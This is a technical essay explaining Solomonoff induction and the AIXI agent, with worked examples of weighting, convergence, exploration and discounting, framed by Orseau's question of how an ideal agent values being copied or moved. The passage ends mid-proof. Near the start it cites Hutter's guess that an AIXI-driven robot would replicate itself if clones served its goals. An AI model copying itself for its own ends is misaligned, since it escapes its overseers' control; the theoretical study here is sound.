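# Solomonoff induction, the AIXI agent, and why their guarantees do not cover an agent that can be copied

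## The agent, its environment and the question of copying

AIXI, which Marcus Hutter proposed in 2000, is a mathematical definition of an ideal reinforcement learning agent with unlimited computing power. Reinforcement learning is the study of programs that learn by trial and error which actions bring them reward. In 2014 Laurent Orseau used the same mathematics to ask whether a program that maximises reward should accept an operator's offer of a reward for moving to another machine. He also asked whether it should accept if the operator first makes a copy on the second machine and erases the original only after both have existed for a moment.

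The question was asked about people before it was asked about software. In *The Multi-slot Framework* (2014), Orseau starts from a device that scans and disassembles a person's body, sends the information at the speed of light to a distant place and reassembles the same body there. The question is whether the result is the same person. No such device exists, but software moves between machines every day, and a program that plans its own future would need some view of how a move affects that future. In the companion paper, *Teleporting Universal Intelligent Agents* (2014), Orseau gives several ideal agents the choice of being moved or copied and finds that their decisions depend on what each one counts as its future.

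Answering the question requires a theory of rational action under unknown conditions, because the program cannot look up what will happen if it accepts. It has to use a record of its past actions and what came back to predict the results of accepting and of refusing, and then compare them. An ideal agent's choice tells us more about the goal of maximising reward than an existing program's would, since an existing program might refuse because of a shallow search or poor use of its record. *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Hutter, 2012) describes two parts of the theory. Sequential decision theory, the mathematics of choosing actions that have effects over time, covers the case in which the agent knows the probabilities that govern its environment. When the agent does not know them, Bayesian statisticians substitute a weighted mixture of hypotheses, which leaves open which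 hypotheses to include and how to weight them.

Ray Solomonoff's *A Formal Theory of Inductive Inference, Part I* (1964) gave each sequence of symbols a prior probability that depends on the length of the input a universal computer needs to print it. Hutter combined this idea with decision theory in *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity* (2000), and a book followed in 2005. In 2011 and 2012, Orseau and Mark Ring relaxed some of the framework's assumptions by considering agents that can modify themselves and agents that their environment can modify or even compute. Orseau then raised the problem of copying in a Machine Intelligence Research Institute interview, *Laurent Orseau on Artificial General Intelligence* (2013), where he asked how anyone could identify an agent as a single entity once it had split itself over many computers and robots. His two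 papers appeared in 2014.

Hutter also asked, among other social questions, whether a robot with AIXI for a brain would replicate. He guessed that it probably would if it believed that clones were useful for its own goals, which treats a clone as a tool. Orseau asks whether the rewards the clone receives are the agent's own rewards, and Hutter's guess does not address that question.

### The interaction loop

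The framework divides time into numbered steps. At each step, the agent outputs an action a, and the environment responds with an observation o. The agent reads a numerical reward, r(o), from the observation, then adds the action and the observation to its record.

Leike (2016), in *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning*, gives the example of a robot. Its actions are the movements of its motors and the data packets it sends over a network, and its observations are the data from its cameras and other sensors. The reward could come from a human supervisor, or from a module that checks whether the robot has reached a preset goal. Cutting the robot's life into steps looks artificial, since the world changes continuously, but as Leike points out, the electronics in a robot run at discrete frequencies anyway. Rewards can also be rare. In Hutter's chess example the agent gets +1 for a win,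 −1 for a loss and 0 at all other times. (Leike and Hutter treat the reward as a separate signal beside the observation. Orseau reads it from the observation, and nothing below depends on the difference.)

The history, h, is the sequence of all actions taken and observations received so far. A policy is a rule that gives an action for every history, including those that never occur. An environment is a rule that gives the probability of the next observation, given the history and the action just taken. For the true environment, μ, this probability is written μ(o | h,a). An environment assigns no probabilities to actions, which the policy determines. Since a policy fixes what the agent does in every situation, Leike usually doesn't distinguish the agent from its policy.

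Most of the literature on reinforcement learning assumes a Markov decision process, in which the last observation and the current action determine the probabilities of what comes next. Most Atari 2600 games fit that assumption once a program combines the last four frames of the screen into one observation. The general framework drops the assumption and lets the environment depend on the whole history. An environment may hide most of its workings from the agent, never return to an earlier state, and contain traps, which are situations that no later action can escape. An agent weighing an irreversible offer needs this generality because it cannot try the offer a hundred times and average the results.

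### Discounting, value and AIMU

An agent with no fixed end to its life faces an endless series of rewards, and the plain sum of such a series can be infinite. Two policies that both earn an infinite total are hard to compare. The usual remedy is a discount factor, a number γ from 0 up to but not including 1, by which each further step of delay multiplies the worth of a reward. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 at the current step counts as 1, the same reward one step later as 0.9, and two steps later as 0.81. A reward of 1 at every step, for ever, is then worth

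1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 1 / (1 − 0.9) = 10.

If no single reward exceeds 1, no future can be worth more than 10 to this agent. The discount factor, γ, determines how far ahead the agent effectively looks. By Leike's formula for the effective horizon, 90 per cent of the total weight falls in the first 22 steps when γ is 0.9 and in the first 230 when γ is 0.99.

The value of a policy is the expected discounted sum of future rewards when the agent follows that policy in a given environment. Orseau writes it as a recursion, here with slightly lighter notation:

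V(h,a) = Σ_o μ(o | h,a) [ r(o) + γ V(h,a,o) ]

The left side is the value of taking action a after history h. The sum on the right runs over every observation o that the environment might return. Each observation contributes its probability times the sum of the reward it contains and the discounted value of what follows. V(h,a,o) is the value of the longer history, from which the policy picks the next action and the same formula applies again. When every step brings a certain reward of 1, the recursion simplifies to V = 1 + 0.9 V, which gives V = 10 as before.

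To apply the formula, suppose the agent can take a safe action that brings a reward of 0.5 at this and every later step, which is worth 5. The alternative is a gamble that brings no reward now, and whose observation reveals one of two outcomes: a reward of 1 at every later step, or no reward ever again. At the time of the choice, the good outcome is worth 0.9 × 10 = 9 and the bad one is worth 0, so the gamble is worth 9 times the probability of the good outcome. If that probability is 0.5, the gamble is worth 4.5 and the agent should take the safe action. If it is 0.6, the gamble is worth 5.4 and the agent should take it, despite a 40 per cent chance of falling into a trap.

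AIMU is the agent that knows the true environment μ and follows the policy with the highest value in μ, using a fixed ordering of the actions to settle ties. Aslanides's *AIXIjs*, an online introduction to AIXI and its relatives, compares the calculation with minimax, which a computer with unlimited power could use to play perfect chess by searching the tree of moves to the end of the game. Minimax alternates between the player's best move and the opponent's best reply, while AIMU replaces the opponent's reply with an average over the observations that might follow its action. A best policy exists under mild conditions, which Leike lists as bounded rewards, finite sets of actions and possible observations, and a discount whose weights have a finite sum.

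The sum over o matters for copying because it runs over alternative next observations, only one of which occurs. There is then one agent with one longer history, so the recursion has a single "next observation" at every step of every possible future. Orseau remarks that in the traditional framework there is "no ambiguity" about what an agent's future observations are, which is obvious for an agent that stays in one place.

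### Programs, universal machines and Kolmogorov complexity

AIMU only plans and has nothing to learn, because it is given μ by definition. No real agent starts out knowing μ. In the gamble above, AIMU knows whether the probability is 0.5 or 0.6, while an agent new to the gamble would have to learn this from experience. AIXI also starts without μ, so it replaces μ with a mixture of all computable environments, giving more weight to simpler ones. The theory of computation provides the definition of "computable" and the measure of "simple" that this mixture needs.

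A program is a finite list of instructions that can be written as a string of bits. In 1936 Alan Turing described a minimal machine for carrying out such instructions. It has a tape of unlimited length, a head that reads and writes one symbol at a time, and a finite table of rules that determines what the head does next. According to the Church–Turing thesis, such a machine can compute anything a person could compute by following a fixed procedure. Rathmanner and Hutter (2011), in *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction*, argue that such machines cover essentially every environment science deals with, since scientific models consist of precise rules. For a world with true randomness, as quantum mechanics implies, they give the machine random input. Orseau instead uses a program whose next instruction is sometimes chosen at random.

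Some Turing machines, called universal, can imitate all the others. Given a coded description of another machine and that machine's input, a universal machine produces the output the other machine would. An ordinary computer does the same when it runs a program, except that its memory is limited. Once a theorist fixes one universal machine U as the reference, every computable process corresponds to strings of bits that U can run, each with a measurable length.

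The Kolmogorov complexity of an object x, written K(x), is the length in bits of the shortest program that makes the reference machine produce x:

K(x) = min { length(p) : U(p) = x }

Rathmanner and Hutter explain Kolmogorov complexity with two thousand-digit numbers. The first is all 9s, so a short program with a loop can print it, and its complexity is low. The second has random digits, and no program for it is much shorter than one that spells them all out. The phrase "a random thousand-digit number" is short, but it fits a vast range of numbers and so does not identify this one. The definition uses the shortest program because every object has endlessly many programs, most of them padded with useless steps. For an environment ν, the complexity K(ν) is roughly the length of the shortest program that behaves as ν does, taking in actions and returning observations.

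Solomonoff used the idea of description complexity before Kolmogorov did. According to the obituary *Raymond J. Solomonoff 1926-2009*, he introduced it as an auxiliary concept while developing his prior probabilities, at about the time Kolmogorov began to lecture on it in Moscow. Solomonoff also proved the invariance theorem, which limits how much an object's complexity can depend on the choice of reference machine. If a 100-bit interpreter lets machine B run any program written for machine A, then no object's complexity on B can exceed its complexity on A by more than 100 bits, however long or complicated the object is.

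Someone can wire any string, however complicated, into the hardware of a universal machine, so that the string's complexity on that machine is 1. Rathmanner and Hutter call the problem a philosophical nuisance that arises only in contrived cases. They assume a "natural" reference machine without such biases, and concede that nobody has a rigorous definition of natural. A fixed difference of 100 bits hardly matters when comparing very long strings, but it can matter a good deal for an agent, at least early on. AIXI's weights halve with every extra bit of program length, so 100 bits can change the relative weight of two environments by a factor of 2^100, and an agent that has just started has little experience with which to correct it.

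## Solomonoff induction: predicting with all programs at once

AIXI's substitute for μ comes from a simpler problem with no actions. Bits arrive one at a time, and before each bit a predictor assigns probabilities to 0 and 1. The environment is a rule, unknown to the predictor, that gives the probability of the next bit from the bits so far. Solomonoff induction combines the predictions of every program that could have printed the sequence so far, with more weight on the shorter ones.

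### Weighting programs by their length

The definition uses a universal monotone machine, which reads its input from left to right and writes its output in order, without erasing any of it. Suppose the input is a sequence of fair coin flips, which the machine runs as a program. The Solomonoff distribution, M(x), is the probability that the output begins with the sequence x.

The flips match a given program p with probability 2^(−length(p)), so M(x) is a sum over programs:

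M(x) = Σ_p 2^(−length(p))

The sum runs over the minimal programs whose output starts with x. A program is minimal for x if the machine has read exactly that program when it writes the last bit of x. Without this restriction, the sum would count the same program again for every string of unread bits added to its end. The probability that a 1 comes next is M(x1) / M(x), where x1 is x followed by a 1.

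Suppose the data so far are 0101, and two programs fit them. A 3-bit program, with weight 1/8, prints 0 and 1 alternately forever. A 7-bit program, with weight 1/128, prints 0101 and then only zeros. (Real machines need longer programs, but short ones keep the arithmetic easy.) Because both programs fit the data, the odds between them are still 16 to 1. If the predictor compares only these two, the alternating program gets 16/17 of the weight, or about 94 per cent.

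Both programs print a 0 as the fifth bit, so they first differ at the sixth, where the predictor gives a 1 a probability of 94 per cent. A 1 would permanently rule out the program that ends in zeros, while a 0 would rule out the alternating program, however short it is. Hutter (2007), in *On Universal Prediction and Bayesian Confirmation*, traces this way of learning to Epicurus's advice to keep every explanation that fits the data and to Occam's razor, the preference for the simplest.

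### From programs to probabilistic environments

Each of these programs prints a fixed sequence, but many real sequences look random. M covers random sequences through programs that keep reading coin flips as they run. Suppose a third program, also 3 bits long, copies every further bit on the input tape to the output. It prints 0101 only if the next four flips are 0101, so the minimal program has 3 + 4 = 7 bits and adds 1/128 to the sum. This is the third program's weight, 1/8, times the probability of flipping 0101, 1/16.

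The pass-through program therefore represents the hypothesis that the bits are fair coin flips. While the bits keep alternating, each new one halves this program's weight relative to the alternating program, so after ten bits the alternating program has 1,024 times as much weight. Troiani and Murfet (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction and Singular Integrals*, call such pass-through programs samplers.

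A second definition starts from the probabilistic environments themselves:

ξ(x) = Σ_ν 2^(−K(ν)) ν(x)

Here ν(x) is the probability that a sequence from environment ν starts with x, and K(ν) is the complexity of ν. The weights 2^(−K(ν)) are the universal prior, and ξ is the universal mixture. By Bayes' rule, the posterior weight of ν after the sequence x is 2^(−K(ν)) ν(x) / ξ(x). This weight grows whenever ν assigned the latest bit a higher probability than ξ did.

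M and ξ agree up to a constant factor that does not depend on x. According to Hutter, deterministic programs suffice because every probabilistic environment is an average of deterministic ones. *Solomonoff induction*, a critical survey by Sterkenburg (2026), states that the two definitions produce exactly the same set of distributions if M ranges over all suitable universal machines and the mixture over all computable choices of positive weights.

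### Programs that stop producing output

In Solomonoff induction, the probabilities of 0 and 1 can add up to less than 1. Suppose a 5-bit program prints 0101 and then runs for ever without writing another bit. It adds 1/32 to M(0101) but nothing to M(01010) or M(01011). If the only other programs were the alternating one and the one that ends in zeros, M(0101) would be 21/128 and M(01010) would be 17/128. The predictor would then give a 0 a probability of about 81 per cent and a 1 a probability of zero, with about 19 per cent assigned to neither.

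A semimeasure is a probability assignment that allows such a loss. It requires only that M(x0) + M(x1) be at most M(x), and that the total at the start be at most 1. Both M and ξ are semimeasures.

Deleting the silent programs would solve the problem, but no program can identify all of them, because deciding whether an arbitrary program will ever write another bit is a form of the halting problem. Solomonoff considered a mixture of computable environments whose probabilities always add up to 1, but Hutter points out that no program can list that class. Around 1970, Leonid Levin enlarged the class to include every semimeasure whose values a program can approach from below. A program can list this larger class, and ξ itself belongs to it.

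Solomonoff also described a way to rescale M so that its probabilities add up to 1, but no program can approach the rescaled values steadily from below. Sterkenburg regards semimeasures as mainly a formal necessity, though some theorists interpret the missing probability as an agent's chance of dying.

### Why the predictions converge

The alternating sequence shows the idea of the proof. The 3-bit program contributes 1/8 to M(x) for every alternating x, however long, so M(x) never falls below 1/8. M(x) is also the product of the probabilities the predictor gave to each bit in turn. None of these probabilities is greater than 1, so they must approach 1 as the sequence continues, or the product would eventually fall below 1/8. For example, the predictor can give the correct bit a probability of one half at most three times, because a fourth would bring the product down to 1/16 or less.

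The general proof starts in the same way. The mixture ξ(x) is a sum of terms that are never negative, and one of them belongs to the true environment μ. Dropping all the others gives an inequality known as dominance:

ξ(x) ≥ 2^(−K(μ)) μ(x)

Dividing by ξ(x) and taking natural logarithms turns it into a limit on how far ξ can fall behind μ:

ln [ μ(x) / ξ(x) ] ≤ K(μ) ln 2

This holds for every sequence that μ can produce, of any length. Averaging the left side over all n-bit sequences, weighted by their probability under μ, gives the relative entropy of μ to ξ, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. Since the left side never exceeds K(μ) ln 2, the relative entropy doesn't either, however large n is.

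The limit applies to whole sequences, but it can be divided among single predictions. Both μ(x) and ξ(x) are products of next-bit probabilities, so the logarithm of their ratio is a sum with one term per bit. The total relative entropy is therefore the sum, over all steps, of the expected relative entropy between the two next-bit predictions. *Learning, Compression, and Meta-Complexity* (2026) identifies this decomposition as the key point of the proof.

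The last step turns relative entropy into squared error. Let p be the probability of a 1 under μ at some step, and q the probability under ξ. A standard result, Pinsker's inequality, puts the relative entropy at that step at no less than 2(p − q)². Adding up over all steps gives the bound that Solomonoff published in 1978:

Σ_t E[ (p_t − q_t)² ] ≤ (ln 2 / 2) K(μ)

E stands for the expectation under μ. If the shortest program for μ has 100 bits, the right side is about 35, so the expected total of the squared errors over an infinite sequence is at most about 35. An error of 0.1 in the probability adds 0.01 to the total, so the expected number of steps with an error of at least 0.1 is at most about 3,500. Because the expected total is finite, the errors tend to zero with probability 1 under μ.

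A similar limit applies to decisions. Hutter (2003), in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, compares a predictor that uses ξ with one that knows μ, where each guesses the next bit and pays 1 for a wrong guess. Let L be the expected number of wrong guesses by the one that knows μ. The one that uses ξ makes at most

2 K(μ) ln 2 + 2 √( L K(μ) ln 2 )

more wrong guesses in expectation. With K(μ) = 100, that comes to about 139 if L is 0. If μ is so random that L reaches a million, the limit is about 16,800 extra mistakes, or 1.7 per cent.

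Neither bound determines when the errors occur. Hutter shows that after n ones, M's probability for a 0 is roughly 2^(−K(n)), which is higher when n has a short description. A program for "print 2^20 ones, then zeros" is short because 2^20 is easy to specify, while most other numbers of about that size take some 20 bits. M therefore gives a 0 more probability after 2^20 ones than after a typical nearby number of ones. Because the total expected error is finite, such rises can't happen too often, but the expected error at a particular step can still be large.

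The total bound can also be far too pessimistic after some data have been observed. Suppose every observation is the same picture, which has a complexity of a million bits. The total bound then allows an error on the order of a million. But after the first picture, the environment has a very short description, "the same again". Hutter gives a bound on future errors that uses the complexity of μ given the data so far, and this bound allows only a small error from then on.

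### What the bound assumes

The proof requires μ to be one of the environments in the mixture, because the dominance bound keeps only μ's term. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) calls this condition by its common name, a "grain of truth". For Solomonoff induction, it means that one computable μ generates the data. This still allows μ to depend on the whole past, so a source that follows one pattern for a year and another afterwards counts as one μ, provided that a program can describe the change.

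The bound is also an expectation under that μ, so it limits the average error over the sequences μ might have produced, not the error on each one. Large excesses are rare, though. For a closely related measure of error, Hutter reports that the total exceeds K(μ) ln 2 by 10 or more with a probability of at most e^(−5), or about 0.7 per cent. Both the sum and the expectation assume that exactly one next bit follows each sequence, which is uncontroversial for a single stream of data.

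Some sources, such as a coin whose chance of heads is a number that no program can compute, have no exact counterpart in the mixture. A statistician would average over all possible biases, as in Laplace's rule, which puts the chance of heads at (k + 1)/(n + 2) after k heads in n flips. Hutter shows that M does as well as any such computable method, up to a constant that depends on the length of the method's program.

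Troiani and Murfet extend the comparison to a wide class of statistical models with continuous parameters. For each model, they construct one program that picks parameters at random, with increasing precision as it runs, and prints data accordingly. The probability that its output starts with a given sequence is always within a factor of about 5.2 of the probability the model gives that sequence when averaged over its parameters. M's extra loss from not knowing the parameters therefore grows at most logarithmically with the amount of data. For the coin, this loss is about 10 bits after a million flips, plus a constant for describing the model.

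Sterkenburg describes another guarantee, which makes no assumption about the source. A predictor's loss on each bit is −log₂ of the probability it gave to the bit that arrived, so a probability of one half gives a loss of 1 bit and a probability of one quarter gives a loss of 2. By dominance, the total loss of ξ on every sequence exceeds that of any predictor ν in the mixture by at most K(ν) bits, so by at most 100 bits if ν has a 100-bit description. If every predictor in the mixture does badly, however, ξ may do badly too.

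### How much the reference machine matters

Program lengths in these formulas depend on the reference machine, but the invariance theorem bounds the effect of changing machines. If machine B can run machine A's programs through a 100-bit interpreter, M on B gives every sequence at least 2^(−100) times the probability that M on A gives it. An interpreter in the other direction gives a corresponding upper bound. Changing machines therefore changes the probabilities by at most a constant factor, the same for all sequences. An extra 100 bits of complexity adds about 35 to the bound on total squared error, and the predictions on both machines still converge to μ.

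Such a factor can outweigh the evidence from a short record. Another universal machine could have a 7-bit program for the alternating sequence and a 3-bit program for 0101 followed by zeros. The same four bits of data would then give the alternating program 6 per cent instead of 94 per cent. Hutter accepts that predictions can be arbitrary for sequences shorter than a typical interpreter.

He replies that nobody has to predict from four bits alone. A forecaster can put all existing scientific knowledge in front of the new data and use M to predict how the combined sequence continues. This sequence is far longer than any ordinary interpreter, so the predictions depend much less on which reasonable machine is chosen.

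The reply works well for a choice between two ordinary programming languages, but it does not rule out a rigged machine on which a short program prints all of that scientific knowledge and then continues absurdly. Sterkenburg notes that if two machines are chosen after a sequence is given, the ratio between the probabilities they assign to it "can be literally anything". He adds that any argument that one machine is the most natural would have to go beyond the convergence theorem, which applies equally to all universal machines, and would look much like an argument for a particular bias. For an agent that acts, a bad choice of machine can do more lasting harm, because the agent's early actions affect which data it receives.

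Sterkenburg also doubts that the theory supports Occam's razor. Convergence depends on dominance, which requires only a positive weight for every environment, so he asks what the preference for short programs adds. *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction* (2026) notes that some semimeasures dominate all the others in the same class without being Solomonoff distributions. Hutter shows, however, that no other prior with a short program can improve the convergence bound by more than a constant. The weights 2^(−K(ν)) therefore affect the guaranteed speed of learning, but the constant depends on the reference machine, so the result cannot show that one machine's measure of simplicity is better than another's.

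### Why no program can compute the predictions

A computer can approximate M(x) by running all programs in parallel, a few steps at a time, and adding 2^(−length(p)) whenever it finds a new minimal program p whose output starts with x. The total only rises, and it converges to M(x). But we can never tell how close the total is, because a short program that has printed nothing for a billion steps may still print x later.

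The predictions are harder to compute than M itself. Each prediction is a ratio, M(x1) / M(x), and the estimates of the numerator and denominator both keep rising, so the estimate of the ratio can go up and down. It converges to the right value, but a longer computation can give a worse estimate than a shorter one.

Any predictor that learns every computable sequence must be incomputable, by an argument that the philosopher Hilary Putnam published in 1963. Suppose that a computable predictor could learn every computable sequence. Someone could then build a sequence by running the predictor at each step and choosing as the next bit one to which it gives a probability of at most one half. This sequence is computable because the predictor is, yet the predictor never gives the correct bit a probability above one half, so it fails to learn the sequence, which contradicts the assumption.

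Sterkenburg uses a similar construction to show that no program can even approach the predictions steadily from below. If one could, a second program could print 1s until the rising estimate of the probability of another 1 passed one half, then print a 0 and start again. The resulting sequence would be computable, yet the predictor would give the wrong bit a probability above one half infinitely often.

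Solomonoff proposed that the theory could serve as a "gold standard" for practical methods, and Hutter lists data compressors among its rough approximations. Sterkenburg considers this weak guidance, because any computable method counts as an approximation under some choice of universal machine and limits on computing time, and no computable method is guaranteed to learn all computable sequences. He also cites a dilemma that Neth published in 2023. Defenders of the theory respond to the objection about incomputability by pointing to approximations, and to the objection about the choice of reference machine by pointing to convergence, but two computable approximations need not converge to the same predictions.

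Other recent work examines which guarantees remain when Solomonoff induction is approximated. *Learning, Compression, and Meta-Complexity* shows that efficient prediction is possible if there is a feasible way to estimate a version of Kolmogorov complexity that limits the programs' running time. This is a large assumption, but whether it holds is an open question, whereas exact Solomonoff induction is known to be impossible to compute.

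*Approximate Solomonoff Induction* (Li and Teng, 2026) studies a predictor that approximates ξ, as a neural network might after training on sequences from many sources. Its error η is the expected number of extra bits it needs, compared with ξ, to encode sequences drawn from ξ. In an environment μ, the predictor's total squared error is still finite, but the bound is now of order K(μ) + η 2^K(μ). If η is a thousandth of a bit, the second term is about 1 when K(μ) is 10, about 1,000 when K(μ) is 20, and about a billion when K(μ) is 40.

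The exponential term comes from openings to which ξ assigns very low probability. Suppose ξ gives an opening a probability of one in a million, and the approximation replaces its next 1,000 predictions after that opening with coin flips. This increases the average loss on sequences drawn from ξ by at most a thousandth of a bit, so a test on such sequences would hardly detect the change. In a deterministic environment that always begins with the opening, each of the 1,000 predictions is off by one half, and together they add 250 to the total squared error. Li and Teng prove that errors of this exponential order can occur in infinitely many environments. If they instead average over environments by prior weight, the extra error is only of order η, so an approximation can predict well in most common environments and still fail badly in a rare one.

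## AIXI: choosing actions with the universal prior

Solomonoff induction predicts a sequence that the predictor cannot influence. An agent's actions change what it observes next, so AIXI needs a separate prediction for each action it might take. It gets these predictions from the same kind of weighted sum over programs, except that each program now takes actions as input and outputs observations. *A Model-Free Universal AI* (Kim and Lee, 2026) defines AIXI as the optimal policy in the mixture ξ. AIXI therefore plans as AIMU does, but with ξ in place of the true environment μ.

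### Programs that respond to actions

Hutter models the agent and its environment as two Turing machines joined by two tapes. The agent writes an action on one tape. The environment reads it and writes an observation on the other tape, which the agent reads before its next action. Each machine also has a work tape that the other cannot read. The environment must write each observation before it reads the next action, so no observation can depend on later actions. Hutter calls programs with this property chronological.

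Leike and Hutter (2015), in *On the Computability of AIXI*, note that such hypotheses, like all environments in the framework, assign no probabilities to actions. This affects how the agent learns. If every hypothesis also predicted actions, then choosing an action would add weight to the hypotheses that had predicted it, before anything came back from the environment. In AIXI, only observations change the weights. (In 2003, Hutter mentioned treating actions as random variables too, as an alternative he had not been able to rule out.)

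Programs also let the agent generalise. Many reinforcement learning methods average the rewards that followed each situation. In the general framework, the situation is the whole history, which only gets longer, so no situation occurs twice and there is nothing to average. A short program that fits the past still gives predictions for histories that have never occurred.

### The formula, read from the inside out

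Hutter writes the simplest version of AIXI in one line. Here k is the current step, m is the last step of the agent's life, and "argmax" picks out the action that gives the highest value:

a_k = argmax_{a_k} Σ_{o_k} max_{a_{k+1}} Σ_{o_{k+1}} … max_{a_m} Σ_{o_m} [ r(o_k) + … + r(o_m) ] Σ_{q : U(q, a_1…a_m) = o_1…o_m} 2^(−length(q))

The innermost sum, over programs q, is evaluated for one complete sequence of actions and observations, from step 1 to step m. The first k − 1 pairs are the agent's actual history, and the rest are one possible future. The sum adds the weights of all programs that print exactly these observations when given exactly these actions, so a program whose output differs from any past observation contributes nothing. Apart from a constant factor, the sum is the probability of the future observations, given the history and the planned actions.

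The square bracket adds up the rewards in that future, and multiplying by the inner sum weights this total by probability. The remaining operations work backwards from step m, the end of the agent's life. At that step, the formula averages over the possible observations for each action and selects the action with the highest average. It then does the same for step m − 1, and so on back to step k, where AIXI takes the selected action.

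Suppose two programs fit the history, one of 10 bits and one of 12, and we can ignore all others. Their weights are 2^(−10) and 2^(−12), a ratio of 4 to 1, so their normalized weights are 0.8 and 0.2. Action 0 gives a reward of 0.4 under both programs. Action 1 gives a reward of 1 under the 10-bit program and 0 under the 12-bit program. With one step left, the expected reward is 0.4 for action 0 and 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0 = 0.8 for action 1, so AIXI picks action 1.

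If action 1 then gives a reward of 0, the 10-bit program's prediction was false, so AIXI discards it permanently and the 12-bit program has all the weight. If the agent had another step, it would take action 0, which is certain to give 0.4. If it had taken action 0 first, it would have received 0.4 under either program and learned nothing about which one was right.

The order of the sums and maxima matters when there is more than one step. If the lengths of the two programs are swapped, the program under which action 1 gives a reward of 1 has only 0.2 of the weight. With one step left, action 1 has an expected reward of 0.2, so AIXI takes action 0, which gives 0.4. With three steps left, taking action 0 every time gives a total of 1.2. Trying action 1 first gives a total of 3 with probability 0.2, because the agent then repeats it. With probability 0.8, the first step gives 0, and the agent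 switches to action 0 for the last two steps and receives 0.8. The expected total is 0.2 × 3 + 0.8 × 0.8 = 1.24, so AIXI tries action 1.

This result depends on choosing the second action after seeing the first observation. An agent that had to fix all three actions in advance could expect at most 1.2. The formula makes AIXI explore when the expected gain from the information exceeds the reward given up to get it, without a separate bonus for curiosity. With two steps left, trying action 1 is worth only 0.72, compared with 0.8 for taking action 0 twice, so AIXI does not try it. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report that Hutter and Orseau co-wrote, describes this as an implicit solution to the trade-off between exploring and collecting known rewards. Whether AIXI explores enough depends on the prior, a question that the theorems on optimality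 address.

### How the weights change with experience

The same agent can be written as a mixture of environments, which is the form Orseau uses. The posterior weight of environment ν has the same form as in Solomonoff induction, with a history h in place of the sequence x:

w_ν(h) = 2^(−K(ν)) ν(h) / ξ(h)

where ν(h) is the probability that ν gives to all the observations in h, given the actions in h. It is a product with one factor per step. The denominator, ξ(h), is the sum of 2^(−K(ν)) ν(h) over all environments, and it makes the weights add up to 1. The value of taking action a after history h is then

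V(h,a) = Σ_ν w_ν(h) Σ_o ν(o | h,a) [ r(o) + γ max_{a′} V(h,a,o,a′) ]

This is AIMU's recursion with an extra average over environments, and AIXI takes the action with the highest value. Orseau's printed equation shows only the prior weights 2^(−K(ν)), so the reader must infer the updating. An agent that used only the prior weights would never learn, because it would use the same mixture at every step. The factor ν(h) updates the weights by giving more weight to environments that predicted the history well.

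In the one-line formula, the condition on q has the same effect, since it removes every program that disagrees with the history. The formula omits the division by ξ(h), but Hutter points out that this divisor is the same for every policy, so it cannot change which action is best.

Stochastic environments gain or lose weight gradually. In a variant of the original example, action 1 gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.9 under the 10-bit environment, and 0 otherwise. If AIXI takes action 1 and receives 0, that result had probability 0.1 under the 10-bit environment and 1 under the 12-bit environment. The weights 0.8 and 0.2 become proportional to 0.08 and 0.2, or about 0.29 and 0.71 after rescaling. The expected reward of action 1 is now 0.29 × 0.9, or about 0.26, so with one step left AIXI takes action 0. A reward of 1 would instead have ruled out the 12-bit environment.

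The convergence bound for Solomonoff induction also holds for these predictions, with almost the same proof, but only for the actions the agent takes. An agent that always takes action 0 may predict the results of action 0 perfectly and still be wrong about action 1.

### Noisy environments and environments that stop

The one-line formula sums over deterministic programs, while ξ sums over environments that may be random. As in Solomonoff induction, both sums cover essentially the same class of environments, because a random environment is an average of deterministic ones. For example, the program that copies coin flips to its output loses half its weight with each bit observed, and so does a fair-coin environment. Hutter therefore needs no separate treatment of noise, and the calculation is the same whether the world is truly random or merely unknown.

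The class must also include environments that may stop sending observations, so ξ is again a semimeasure. Wyeth and Hutter (2025) compare two interpretations of the missing probability for an agent in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*.

On one reading, it is the chance that the agent dies and receives nothing more. In an example from Wyeth and Hutter, one action always gives a reward of 1, while another gives 2 but has a 50 per cent chance, each time, of ending the interaction before the reward arrives. If the rewards at successive steps are weighted by 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, the expected total is 1 for always taking the safe action and 2/3 for always taking the dangerous one.

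Wyeth and Hutter find it just as natural to read the missing probability as ignorance, since a program that stops producing output may have no further prediction. For discounted rewards, their calculation under this reading gives the same standard value. The two readings can give different results for agents with other goals, and Wyeth and Hutter know of no strong argument that the missing probability tends to match a real chance of death.

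The inner sum in the one-line formula includes only programs that print all m observations, so it leaves out any reward from a program that stops earlier. Leike and Hutter construct an environment in which one action gives a reward of 1 and ends the interaction, while the other gives a tiny reward and leads to an endless future without rewards. An agent that counts only futures that continue takes the tiny reward, whereas an agent that follows the recursion V(h,a) takes the 1 because it counts each reward when it arrives. The two methods agree in environments that never stop, so the difference does not affect AIMU.

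### How far ahead the agent looks

Once the reference machine and the sets of actions and observations are fixed, the formula still needs a horizon m or a discount. Hutter calls this choice the only significant arbitrariness in the model. A fixed lifetime works if someone knows how long the agent will run, but people rarely do. Orseau uses a constant discount factor γ, which suits an agent that survives each step with probability γ. However, this sets a time scale of about 1/(1 − γ) steps that has no basis in the theory.

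The choice can change what the agent does. Suppose the future is endless in the swapped example, where action 1 probably gives no reward. With γ = 0.5, always taking action 0 has value 0.8 and trying action 1 first has value 0.72, so AIXI never finds out what action 1 does. With γ = 0.9, the values are 4 and 4.88, so AIXI tries action 1 immediately.

Letting the horizon go to infinity without discounting does not solve the problem. Hutter imagines an agent that earns s² days of holiday by working s days in a row, and receives rewards only on holiday. If it lives for 110 days, its best plan is to work for 10 and rest for 100. A longer life makes a longer stretch of work worthwhile. An agent that lives forever can always do better by working one more day, so it never takes a holiday or receives any reward. Even AIMU fails in this way, so the fault is in the goal and not in what the agent knows.

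Hutter also considers horizons that grow with the agent's age, much as people of age k seldom plan more than k years ahead. In 2003 he preferred to weight the reward at step k by 2^(−K(k)), which makes the effective horizon grow faster than any computable function. Genewein and colleagues still list the discounting scheme among the things someone must specify, because there is no unique best trade-off between near and distant rewards.

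### How incomputable AIXI is

No program can compute AIXI's actions, whichever universal machine is used as the reference. Leike and Hutter prove this with an environment that penalizes predictable actions. Suppose a program did compute AIXI's actions. An environment could then run this program alongside the agent, giving a reward of 0 while the agent's actions match the program's output and a reward of 1 at every step after the first mismatch.

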